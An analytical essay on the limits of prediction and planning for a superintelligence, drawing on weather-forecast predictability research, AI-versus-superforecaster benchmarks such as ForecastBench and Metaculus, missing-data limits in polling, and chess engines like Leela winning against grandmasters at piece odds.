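Physicists can quantify some of the limits on any mind that Genewein and colleagues list. For example, by Landauer's principle, a computer at room temperature must use at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit of information. At that minimum, a computer running on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses, could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. This limit is real, but it is too high to explain why a machine would stop near the human level.

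Other limits concern action rather than thought. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible, but nobody could build them with a finite amount of energy and space. Even when a design can be built, building it takes time and materials, so a mind that found the perfect design instantly would still have to wait for the result.

Genewein and colleagues concede, though, that such limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible. The speed of light means nobody on Earth can get a reply from Mars in less than about six minutes, but it doesn't determine whether someone could design a better vaccine. That depends on details of biology that no general theory of intelligence contains.

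## Weather forecasting

Meteorologists can forecast day-to-day weather about ten days ahead, and most think nobody will ever forecast it much more than two weeks ahead. This limit would come from the atmosphere rather than the forecaster, so it would apply to one person, a billion people working together and a superintelligence. It is also close to what people already achieve, unlike the limits set by the speed of light or the minimum energy of computation.

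### How errors grow

To forecast the weather, a computer starts with an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and calculates how that state will change. The estimate is always slightly wrong, because instruments can't measure everything. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that two slightly different states can develop into very different weather, although both follow the same physical laws. Forecasters can't tell which of many nearly identical states is the true one, so they can't tell which weather will follow.

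While errors are small, they double at a fairly steady rate. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate:

useful range = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / starting error)

Suppose errors double every 1.5 days and the user can tolerate an error 100 times the starting error. The error reaches that size after between six and seven doublings, so the forecast is useful for about ten days. Measuring the starting state ten times as accurately adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which is about five more days. Another tenfold improvement would add five more. Each extra day is harder to get than the last, but this formula sets no upper limit on the forecast's range.

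*Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (Lorenz, 1982) estimated how quickly small forecast errors double by comparing forecasts that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had made on different days for the same date. Over 100 winter days, small differences between these forecasts doubled about every 2.4 days. Earlier computer models had given doubling times of three to five days.

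If errors double every three days, halving the measurement errors would add three days to every forecast. Lorenz thought this was too optimistic because the models did not explicitly include thunderstorms or dust whirls, in which errors double within hours or minutes.

### Why perfect instruments might not be enough

Lorenz had made a stronger claim in 1969. Even with perfect observations of the large weather systems, uncertainty about the small ones would create errors in the large ones after a day or so. These errors would be about as big as those from the poor measurements of the time, and would then grow in the same way. People use "butterfly effect" for both claims, but only this one implies a limit that better measurements can't remove.

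The limit depends on how quickly errors spread from small weather systems to larger ones. Lecture slides from ECMWF (2017) give a simple version of the argument. Suppose errors take one day to spread from systems 200 km across to systems 400 km across. Below about 400 km, the way wind energy varies with size means that each halving of size cuts this time by about 37%. Errors then need 0.63 days to spread from 100 km to 200 km, 0.40 days from 50 km to 100 km, and so on. The total time to reach 400 km never exceeds 2.7 days, however small the scale at which the errors start. If every step took a full day, as the same argument implies for the larger systems, measuring ever smaller details would keep extending the forecast.

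Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used ECMWF's main physics-based model to study how far ahead midlatitude weather can be predicted. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, with slightly different starting states. When the differences matched the real uncertainty in the measurements, after 10 to 12 days the forecasts from the same date were no more alike than randomly chosen weather. When the differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days. They estimated that reducing the starting errors further would extend the limit by only hours or minutes.

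They describe the growth of the error ε, measured as a share of its maximum, with this equation:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε)

Here *a* is the growth rate of errors that already exist, and *b* is the rate at which small-scale weather adds new ones. The last factor stops the growth when the forecast is no better than chance. While errors are well below their maximum, the range formula becomes:

useful range = doubling time × log₂((tolerable error + c) / (starting error + c)), where c = b/a

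The table compares the two formulas for a doubling time of 1.5 days. The value of *c*, a thousandth of the tolerable error, is only an illustration.

| Starting error | Range if errors only double | Range if small scales add errors |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 10.0 days | 9.8 days |
| A tenth of that | 14.9 days | 13.5 days |
| A hundredth | 19.9 days | 14.7 days |
| A thousandth | 24.9 days | 14.9 days |
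| Zero | No limit | 15.0 days |

The first tenfold improvement is worth almost four days even with the small-scale errors, and the second is worth little more than one.

According to Penn State, Zhang said when announcing the result, "We believe we have found that limit." But the experiment treats a model as a perfect copy of the atmosphere. A second model with a finer grid gave similar results, although Zhang and colleagues could do only one pair of ten-day runs with it. They expect future models to include more small-scale instability, which would probably shorten the limit.

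The two-week figure is also much older than this evidence. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024) traces it to a 1960s model in which errors doubled every five days, and does not rule out prediction further ahead. Errors that double every five days grow about sevenfold in two weeks, while errors that double every 1.5 days grow about 650-fold. Because the old and new estimates differ on how errors grow, their agreement on the limit is partly luck.

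### Forecasts in 2026

Meteorologists usually consider a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal conditions have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures. Zhang and colleagues report that, by this measure, the useful range of ECMWF's forecasts grew from seven days to about ten in 30 years. In 1982 Lorenz thought that ten-day forecasts could become as good as seven-day forecasts were then, which is about what happened. Forecasts of temperatures near the ground have improved more slowly. Haiden (2026) puts the gain at about 1% a year for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

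AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours or a day later, then use that prediction as the start of the next step. Few people had expected this to work so well. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from past data would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was based on having to find a past state of the atmosphere nearly identical to the present one, but neural networks can also learn from similar events in other places.

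ECMWF began issuing regular AI forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, its AI system outperformed the physics-based one for most variables, with errors 5% to 15% lower at ranges of up to 15 days. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones much better, though it tended to underestimate their strength. If errors double every 1.5 days, cutting them by 15% lets a forecast reach about eight hours further ahead with the same accuracy. The gain can be larger at long range, where errors grow more slowly, and for rain and snow it was as much as a day.

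These improvements are useful, but they don't extend forecasts far past ten days. AI models can run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as conventional ones (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*). This speed makes forecasts cheaper and lets people run many more of them, but running the same model faster doesn't let it predict further ahead.

### A month ahead, with hindsight

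Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to look for starting states that would have led to good forecasts much further ahead. For each date, they did the following:

1. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the starting state.
2. They compared it with what the weather had actually done.
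3. They worked backwards through the neural network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error.
4. They made those changes and repeated the process, gradually lengthening the forecast.

Adjusting the starting state improved the forecast for all 732 starting times tested in 2020. Squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the adjustment used more precise arithmetic and was fitted to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill until day 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the measurements.

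Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being predicted. The changes might also compensate for GraphCast's errors instead of correcting the starting state. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather was at some disadvantage, because it could use only one of the two adjusted states that GraphCast starts from.

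Some of the changes to the starting states look like real corrections. On average, the changes strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that the standard estimates understate the strength of part of this circulation. But adding the average change alone to every starting state reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from tailoring each change to the particular weather that followed.

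### Whether AI models miss the butterfly effect

A month-long forecast may be easier to find in GraphCast than in the real atmosphere, because tiny errors do not seem to grow rapidly in AI models. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared six AI models with a conventional one. In the most detailed version of the conventional model, the energy of tiny errors grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it rained heavily. In a coarser version, forecasts stayed useful for at most 12 to 13 days, however small the starting errors were.

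None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour consistently. Some showed no limit, and smaller starting errors always added more days. Others levelled off, but only because of numerical noise, mostly from rounding on graphics chips. GraphCast levelled off at about 15 days on a graphics chip and 17 on an ordinary processor. Selz and Craig conclude that conventional models are more reliable on this question, although all their runs started from a single date.

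Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not another run of the same model. If small-scale errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, they argue, no starting state should have produced a good forecast for longer. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some independent support. They studied simulations of two winter storms and concluded that errors in the large systems may often be what limits forecasts.

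The reply is weaker than it looks because the search used hindsight. Suppose a cluster of thunderstorms pushes a large weather system off course on day ten. No forecaster could have known this on day one, but the change of course is in the record. A search that uses the record can find a slightly wrong starting state that happens to lead to the same place. A good match a month later therefore doesn't show that the true starting state would have been enough to predict the weather that far ahead.

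A newer explanation is that AI models miss the butterfly effect for the same reason that they forecast well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training data leave out small, fast weather, so the models learn its average effect on large systems but not how quickly it spreads errors.

Researchers tested AI forecasting on a simple artificial system with eight slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. A model trained only on widely spaced records of the slow variables forecast them well, but it showed no butterfly effect, and its errors grew about eight times too slowly. A model trained on the complete data showed rapid error growth like the real system's, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. A good AI forecaster can therefore make a system look much more predictable than it is.

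Pangu-Weather has the same trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while its version with one-hour steps shows something closer to a butterfly effect but is useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this difference may arise simply because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can introduce error.

Newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts don't clearly solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested four and found that errors in large weather systems grew realistically. Only one model started with small-scale errors low enough in magnitude to test for the rapid early growth, and that growth did not appear. Chen and colleagues, like Selz and Craig, used a single starting date.

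### What a better forecaster could gain

The evidence for some limit is strong, because physics-based models with different grids all show one. How many days ahead it lies is less certain. Vonich and Hakim cite other detailed simulations that put it at 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Their own result might mean the limit is even later, but nobody has yet made a useful month-long forecast of daily weather in advance.

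If Zhang and colleagues are right, a perfect model using today's measurements would lose all skill after 10 to 12 days. Actual forecasts are already useful for nine or ten days, so a superhuman forecaster who improved only the model might gain a day or two. The forecaster might also infer a more accurate starting state from the existing measurements, but no forecaster could tell which of the many states that fit those measurements equally well is the true one.

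Better data would help more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the error in a forecast's starting conditions by about 20% would add one day to its useful range, halving the error would add two, and cutting it by 90% would add up to five. A gain of five days would exceed what forecasters achieved in the previous 30 years. To forecast further ahead, a superintelligence would probably do better to design new instruments than to think harder about readings from the old ones.

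## Forecasting human events

Nobody has equations for elections and wars like those for the atmosphere, so nobody can calculate how far ahead such events can be predicted. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless think people are already close to the limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they attribute much of the error in geopolitical forecasts to chance in the events themselves, which no forecaster can remove. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially teams with simple automated tools.

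They think chess differs from most real-world tasks because speed matters so much in it that machines can far outperform people. They are unsure how to count small human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An AI that only corrected people's calibration would be more accurate without understanding events any better, so it is unclear whether such an AI would refute the prediction.

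### The Brier score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a government an 80% chance of winning an election. The score is 0.04 if the government wins and 0.64 if it loses. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

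Even a perfect forecaster would not score zero on average. If *q* is the best probability that anybody could give with the available information, a forecaster who says *p* can expect:

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If the best possible forecast in the example, *q*, is 70%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. Better thinking could remove only the 0.01, which comes from the gap between the two forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming that this gap is already small for good human forecasters. Their claim is hard to test because nobody can observe *q*. The value of *q* also depends on the information available, so somebody with a secret poll could expect a lower score than somebody who only thought harder.

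### Superforecasters

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that they had done little better than chance on average, and worse than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

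In 2011 a US intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament. Tetlock entered a team of several thousand volunteers, who mostly answered questions about the following year. He called the best 2% "superforecasters". Most of them stayed near the top in later years, so they weren't merely lucky. They predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than ordinary volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead. But in 2015 Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that they knew of no evidence that anyone could predict anything but the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead.

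Forecast accuracy declines faster on some subjects than on others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise gave no advantage at short range. Human events therefore have no single forecasting horizon like the two weeks meteorologists give for daily weather.

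The superforecasters also show that the best performance so far may not be the limit. In 2005, a reader could have taken Tetlock's results as evidence that politics was close to unpredictable. A few years later, ordinary volunteers did much better, at least over shorter periods, after researchers selected them, trained them and let them work in teams.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices, and its "market" questions come from forecasting websites. All the questions are about future events, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In 2024 the superforecasters were clearly better than the best language model.

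In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed between them about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which depend more on judgement about unusual events. An earlier post from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had projected parity for November 2026.

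*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although Tetlock's experiments had found that teams do better than individuals. The sample is also small. *The copier line* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' market score is based on 57 questions but counts as much towards their overall score as their score on 521 dataset questions.

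An AI system could also match people on market questions by copying the market price, without much judgement of its own. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line* examined 423,396 market forecasts from 572 entries on ForecastBench and found no forecaster that reliably beat the price it was given.

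Scores from different months are also hard to compare. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect:

index = 100 × (1 − √(Brier score))

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 in April 2026, or 80 on the index. In August their index was 75.6, although it was based on the same 2024 forecasts. It probably fell because more questions had been settled and ForecastBench had revised its estimates of their difficulty.

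The forecasting website Metaculus avoids some of these problems by having ten professional forecasters compete in each tournament. They can see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the AI systems, or bots, can't see them. The ten best bots, chosen on separate questions, form the opposing team. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

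If the bots gave the actual outcome a 60% probability and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots score about −9.5. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each average into a typical ratio between the bots' and the professionals' probabilities.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of the professionals' |
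|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so a test of this size could easily miss a small advantage for either side. Wilson reports that the professionals were still slightly ahead in summer, but their lead was well within what chance could explain. In the individual rankings, people held six of the top ten places in summer, including the top four, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

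Bots have also done well in open competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with one of the competing companies. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) describes this prediction as already false or soon to be false, which is premature because AI has so far only matched them. If people are near the limit of forecasting skill, the bots' scores should level off at about zero; otherwise, the bots should soon be clearly ahead. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which is happening.

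Even if forecasting bots stayed near the human level for a long time, that would not prove that people had reached the limit of how well events can be predicted. Bots learn from human writing and often use market prices, which could keep them near the human level even if better forecasts were possible.

### How much room might be left

The forecaster Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly superhuman. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most events that people care about to a match between two top teams. He argues that even a superintelligence could do little better than give the higher-ranked team a chance of about 60%. A forecaster who correctly says 60% can expect a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. In 2010, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, had a typical error only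 3% lower than that of simple statistical models for American football and 6% lower for box-office revenue.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a special case. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because people don't want to watch a game with a certain winner. The best forecasters do better than always guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points in Reeves's sports data, but by 0.13 on Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical.

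This comparison shows that politics is easier to predict than sport, but it is weak evidence of how much forecasts could still improve. Part of the 0.13 comes from questions with almost certain answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. Anyone can beat a 50% guess on those questions, and a superintelligence could hardly do better than an ordinary person.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. To estimate how far, he uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that AI's final lead over people will be as large as some earlier improvement:

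| Earlier improvement | AI's final score | Average forecast for events that happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| From statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From professional forecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| From the best human chess players to chess programs | 85 | 62% |

The figures in the last column look unimpressive because they are averages. A well-calibrated forecaster could reach 62% by splitting the questions with a market probability of 50% into two equal groups and giving one about 75% and the other about 25%. That would cut the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19, a large gain for anybody who has to act on the forecasts. To reach 54%, the forecaster would give the groups 64% and 36%, and the expected score would fall to 0.23.

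These are illustrations rather than evidence. Alexander calls his conversions between scales napkin maths, and the chess example assumes that forecasting has as much room for improvement as chess, which is the point in dispute.

Better evidence comes from errors that someone has removed. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. The market was therefore below the ceiling, although this result doesn't show by how much.

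Forecasts of AI progress are another example. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. Last summer they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But a forecaster who noticed mistakes in the same direction every year could correct for them. Some experts doubt that there is a pattern, and many of the misses may have a single cause.

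### Rich data and weak predictions

The Fragile Families Challenge tested the limit of forecasting more directly by giving 160 teams of researchers the same data. The data included nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams used it to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020.

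The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The 160 teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were far closer to one another than to what happened to the families. Another team with the same data would probably not have done much better.

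To find out why, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their conclusions in 2024. Some important influences came after the last survey the teams could use, and the surveys had never asked about others or had measured them only roughly. No method could recover this information from the data. But part of the error came from having only a few thousand families to learn from, because an algorithm may then miss a complicated pattern that is there. A mind that already knew a great deal about families might find the pattern and predict somewhat better than the teams did.

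Chance can also limit predictions when data are plentiful. In 2016 Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with extensive information about the posts and the people who wrote them, their best model explained less than half of the variation. Most of its accuracy came from data on how widely each person's earlier posts had spread.

They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, which let them repeat the process with the same post. A post could spread widely in one run and barely spread in the next, depending on who happened to pass it on. Accurate prediction was possible in theory, but only if all posts were about equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Slight uncertainty about a post's appeal considerably lowered the maximum possible accuracy. The exact figures depend on the simulation,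 but the same mechanism plausibly applies to songs, books and political slogans.

### Facts that the data leave open

Some questions have a definite answer that no amount of reasoning about the available data can reveal, as the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski argue in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main concern is missing data.

Suppose a pollster calls 1,000 voters, 600 answer, and 360 of those support a particular candidate. Support among the people who answered is 60%. The other 400 might all oppose the candidate or all support her, so her support among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 36% to 76%. If *r* is the share of people who answer and *s* is the candidate's support among them, the limits are:

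lowest = r × s

highest = r × s + (1 − r)

The gap between the limits is always 1 − *r*, the share of people who didn't answer. Calling a million voters would not narrow the gap if 40% of them still didn't answer. A superintelligence with only these answers would face the same limits.

To narrow the range, the pollster needs either a different kind of data or an assumption. If she assumes that support among the silent voters is within ten percentage points of support among the others, it lies between 50% and 70%, and total support is between 56% and 64%. If she assumes that support is the same in both groups, she gets exactly 60%, but she can't check this assumption with the data she has.

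Real polls have far more missing data. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about those who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that present AI methods will find better assumptions than people do, since these methods usually treat people who didn't respond as similar to those who did. They allow that a different kind of AI might someday find an approach that no human would think of.

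The argument is correct for a fixed set of data, but forecasters know more than one poll. They also know how far polls have usually missed in past elections. A study of 4,221 state polls from 1998 to 2014, which Dominitz and Manski also discuss, found a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. The next election may not follow that pattern, but given this record, a range of almost 99 points is far too cautious. A better forecaster could know more such records, judge better which still apply, and find out more about the people who didn't answer.

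The same problem affects forecasts about the results of a decision. If a city cuts its police budget, nobody can observe what crime would have been without the cut. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are now studying questions of cause and effect in *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Experiments with real policies can estimate average effects, but they can't show what would have happened in a particular city if it had chosen differently.

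### Better patterns and better simulations

In 2017 the researcher Kaj Sotala accepted that prediction has limits but argued that this does not mean people are close to them. He drew on research into human expertise, according to which much of an expert's skill comes from recognising familiar patterns and mentally simulating what would happen next. A person can study only so many cases in a career and follow only a few possible futures at once. Sotala argued that an AI system could be better than people at both recognising patterns and simulating outcomes.

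The Fragile Families results suggest that better pattern recognition helps little when the important facts are missing from the data. It should help more when the facts exist but are scattered across more documents than any team could read. Simulation is limited because small errors can grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasts. It is still useful when people can revise their decisions as events unfold, because each forecast then only has to reach the next decision.

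## Games played with a handicap

A forecast is only as useful as what someone can do with it, and often someone else is working against them. Board games can measure the value of better planning in such contests, because the better planner can start with fewer pieces.

A competent player of noughts and crosses can always draw, however well the opponent plans. Checkers is far harder, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that it is also a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat their program.

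Nobody has solved chess, but it is probably also a draw with perfect play. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use chess programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) reports that strong correspondence tournaments now regularly end without a single win.

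The best programs also draw with one another when they start from fair positions. In the 2018–19 final of their main championship, 81 of 100 games were draws, compared with 36 in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The drop is probably due to the choice of openings rather than worse play. Organisers have to start games from positions that favour one side, with each program playing both sides, because otherwise they can't tell which of the top programs is stronger, according to an African Chess Confederation report on the 2022 final.

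### A knight, a rook or a queen down

A player who starts a knight down would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent. But people make mistakes, and programs based on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, have become very good at provoking them.

Earlier programs struggled to beat grandmasters at knight odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best result with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. A new version of Leela then won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at the same speed, in an unofficial online match.

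The table adds results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Grandmasters usually have an international rating of at least 2500.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s per move | Lenderman | 18 | 83% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 59 | 75% |
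| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 17 club players and masters, average 2166 | 31 | 71% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 at blitz | 34 | 41% |

Xiong was the only player to come out ahead in the last of these challenges, although grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at that speed. Even without its queen, Leela is roughly a match for an international master in fast games. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of games at three minutes plus two seconds per move, in which a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even when Leela had White. Lichess ratings at this level are nearly 300 points higher than international ratings. One spectator, quoted in *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (Restrepo, 2024), compared these wins to finding "a way to win at tic tac toe".

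Most of these games were online, where people choose when and how seriously to play. A player who graphed the results in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suspects that they overstate the program's strength. The Jerusalem games are better evidence, because they offered prize money and the organisers guarded against cheating. Nobody there won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some people lost with more than 90%. Many of the players were teenagers, who are often stronger than their ratings, so Leela may have done even better than its score suggests.

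### Playing for mistakes

An ordinary chess program looks for the move that does best against perfect replies. If it starts a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it has little basis for choosing moves that are hard for its opponent to answer over moves that are easy. Leela's developers instead trained it against a program that imitates strong human play. According to another post in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, this opponent simulates a grandmaster for the smaller handicaps and a master for queen odds.

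*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) also changes how the program searches. Ordinary AlphaZero-style search concentrates more and more on the opponent's best reply as it identifies that reply. Joshi's version stops updating its estimate of how the opponent will reply after a limited number of visits, but keeps searching its own moves in full. The table gives its win rate at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

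| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Suppose a trap gives Leela a 50% chance of winning if the opponent falls into it and 5% otherwise, while a quiet move gives 15%. If the first few looks suggest that the opponent will fall for the trap 80% of the time, Joshi's search values the trap at 41%, and Leela plays it. A deep ordinary search finds the correct reply and values the trap at 5%, so Leela plays the quiet move. This invented example shows how searching further can make a program worse at beating people.

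The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that keeping up the tension matters much more in odds games than playing the best moves, and that Leela often has to accept an even worse position to get winning chances. Its wins therefore depend on the opponent's weaknesses as well as its own skill. Better planning can't rescue a lost position unless the opponent makes mistakes.

### What happens when people get more time

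People do much better against Leela with more time to think. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at rook odds, people play about 600 Elo points better in slow games than in blitz, compared with about 500 in ordinary chess. The estimate is rough because it compares different players. Leela moved quickly in both slow and blitz games, so the difference comes mainly from the humans' thinking time.

A 60-move game at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move allows 24 times as much time as one at three minutes plus two seconds per move. A person who thought 24 times as fast could therefore play blitz as well as they play slow games, a gain of about 130 rating points per doubling of speed. Leela's developers think that at the slow speed, an international master rated about 2400 could break even at rook odds, and a grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds. So these victories don't require a kind of thinking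 that humans who thought faster couldn't match.

Thinking time also has a large effect in faster games. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that when people had one minute plus one second per move, an early version won 178 games at knight odds, drew two and lost none. With at least five minutes plus five seconds per move, players rated about 2630 could break even. In theory, anyone who can win with enough time has some time limit at which the match is even.

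The handicap also leaves a planner with fewer options to combine, because it has fewer pieces. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter kept exchanging pieces until they could check every reply.

### Diminishing returns to search

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra move a program looks ahead, counting both sides' moves, multiplies the positions it must examine by about 35. Doubling the computing power therefore lets it look only about a fifth of a move further. Programs can safely ignore many moves, which in the ideal case cuts the multiplier to about 6, but doubling the computing power still adds only about 0.4 of a move.

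Small increases in depth can still be valuable. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power was associated with about 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. But the gains shrink as play improves. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reports an experiment in which Komodo 9.3 played itself with one side given twice as much time, starting from ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move. The gain fell with each successive doubling, from 144 Elo points for the first to 51 for the eighth, while draws rose from 49% to 77%. By 2026, Blass, in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, put the gain for top programs at almost zero.

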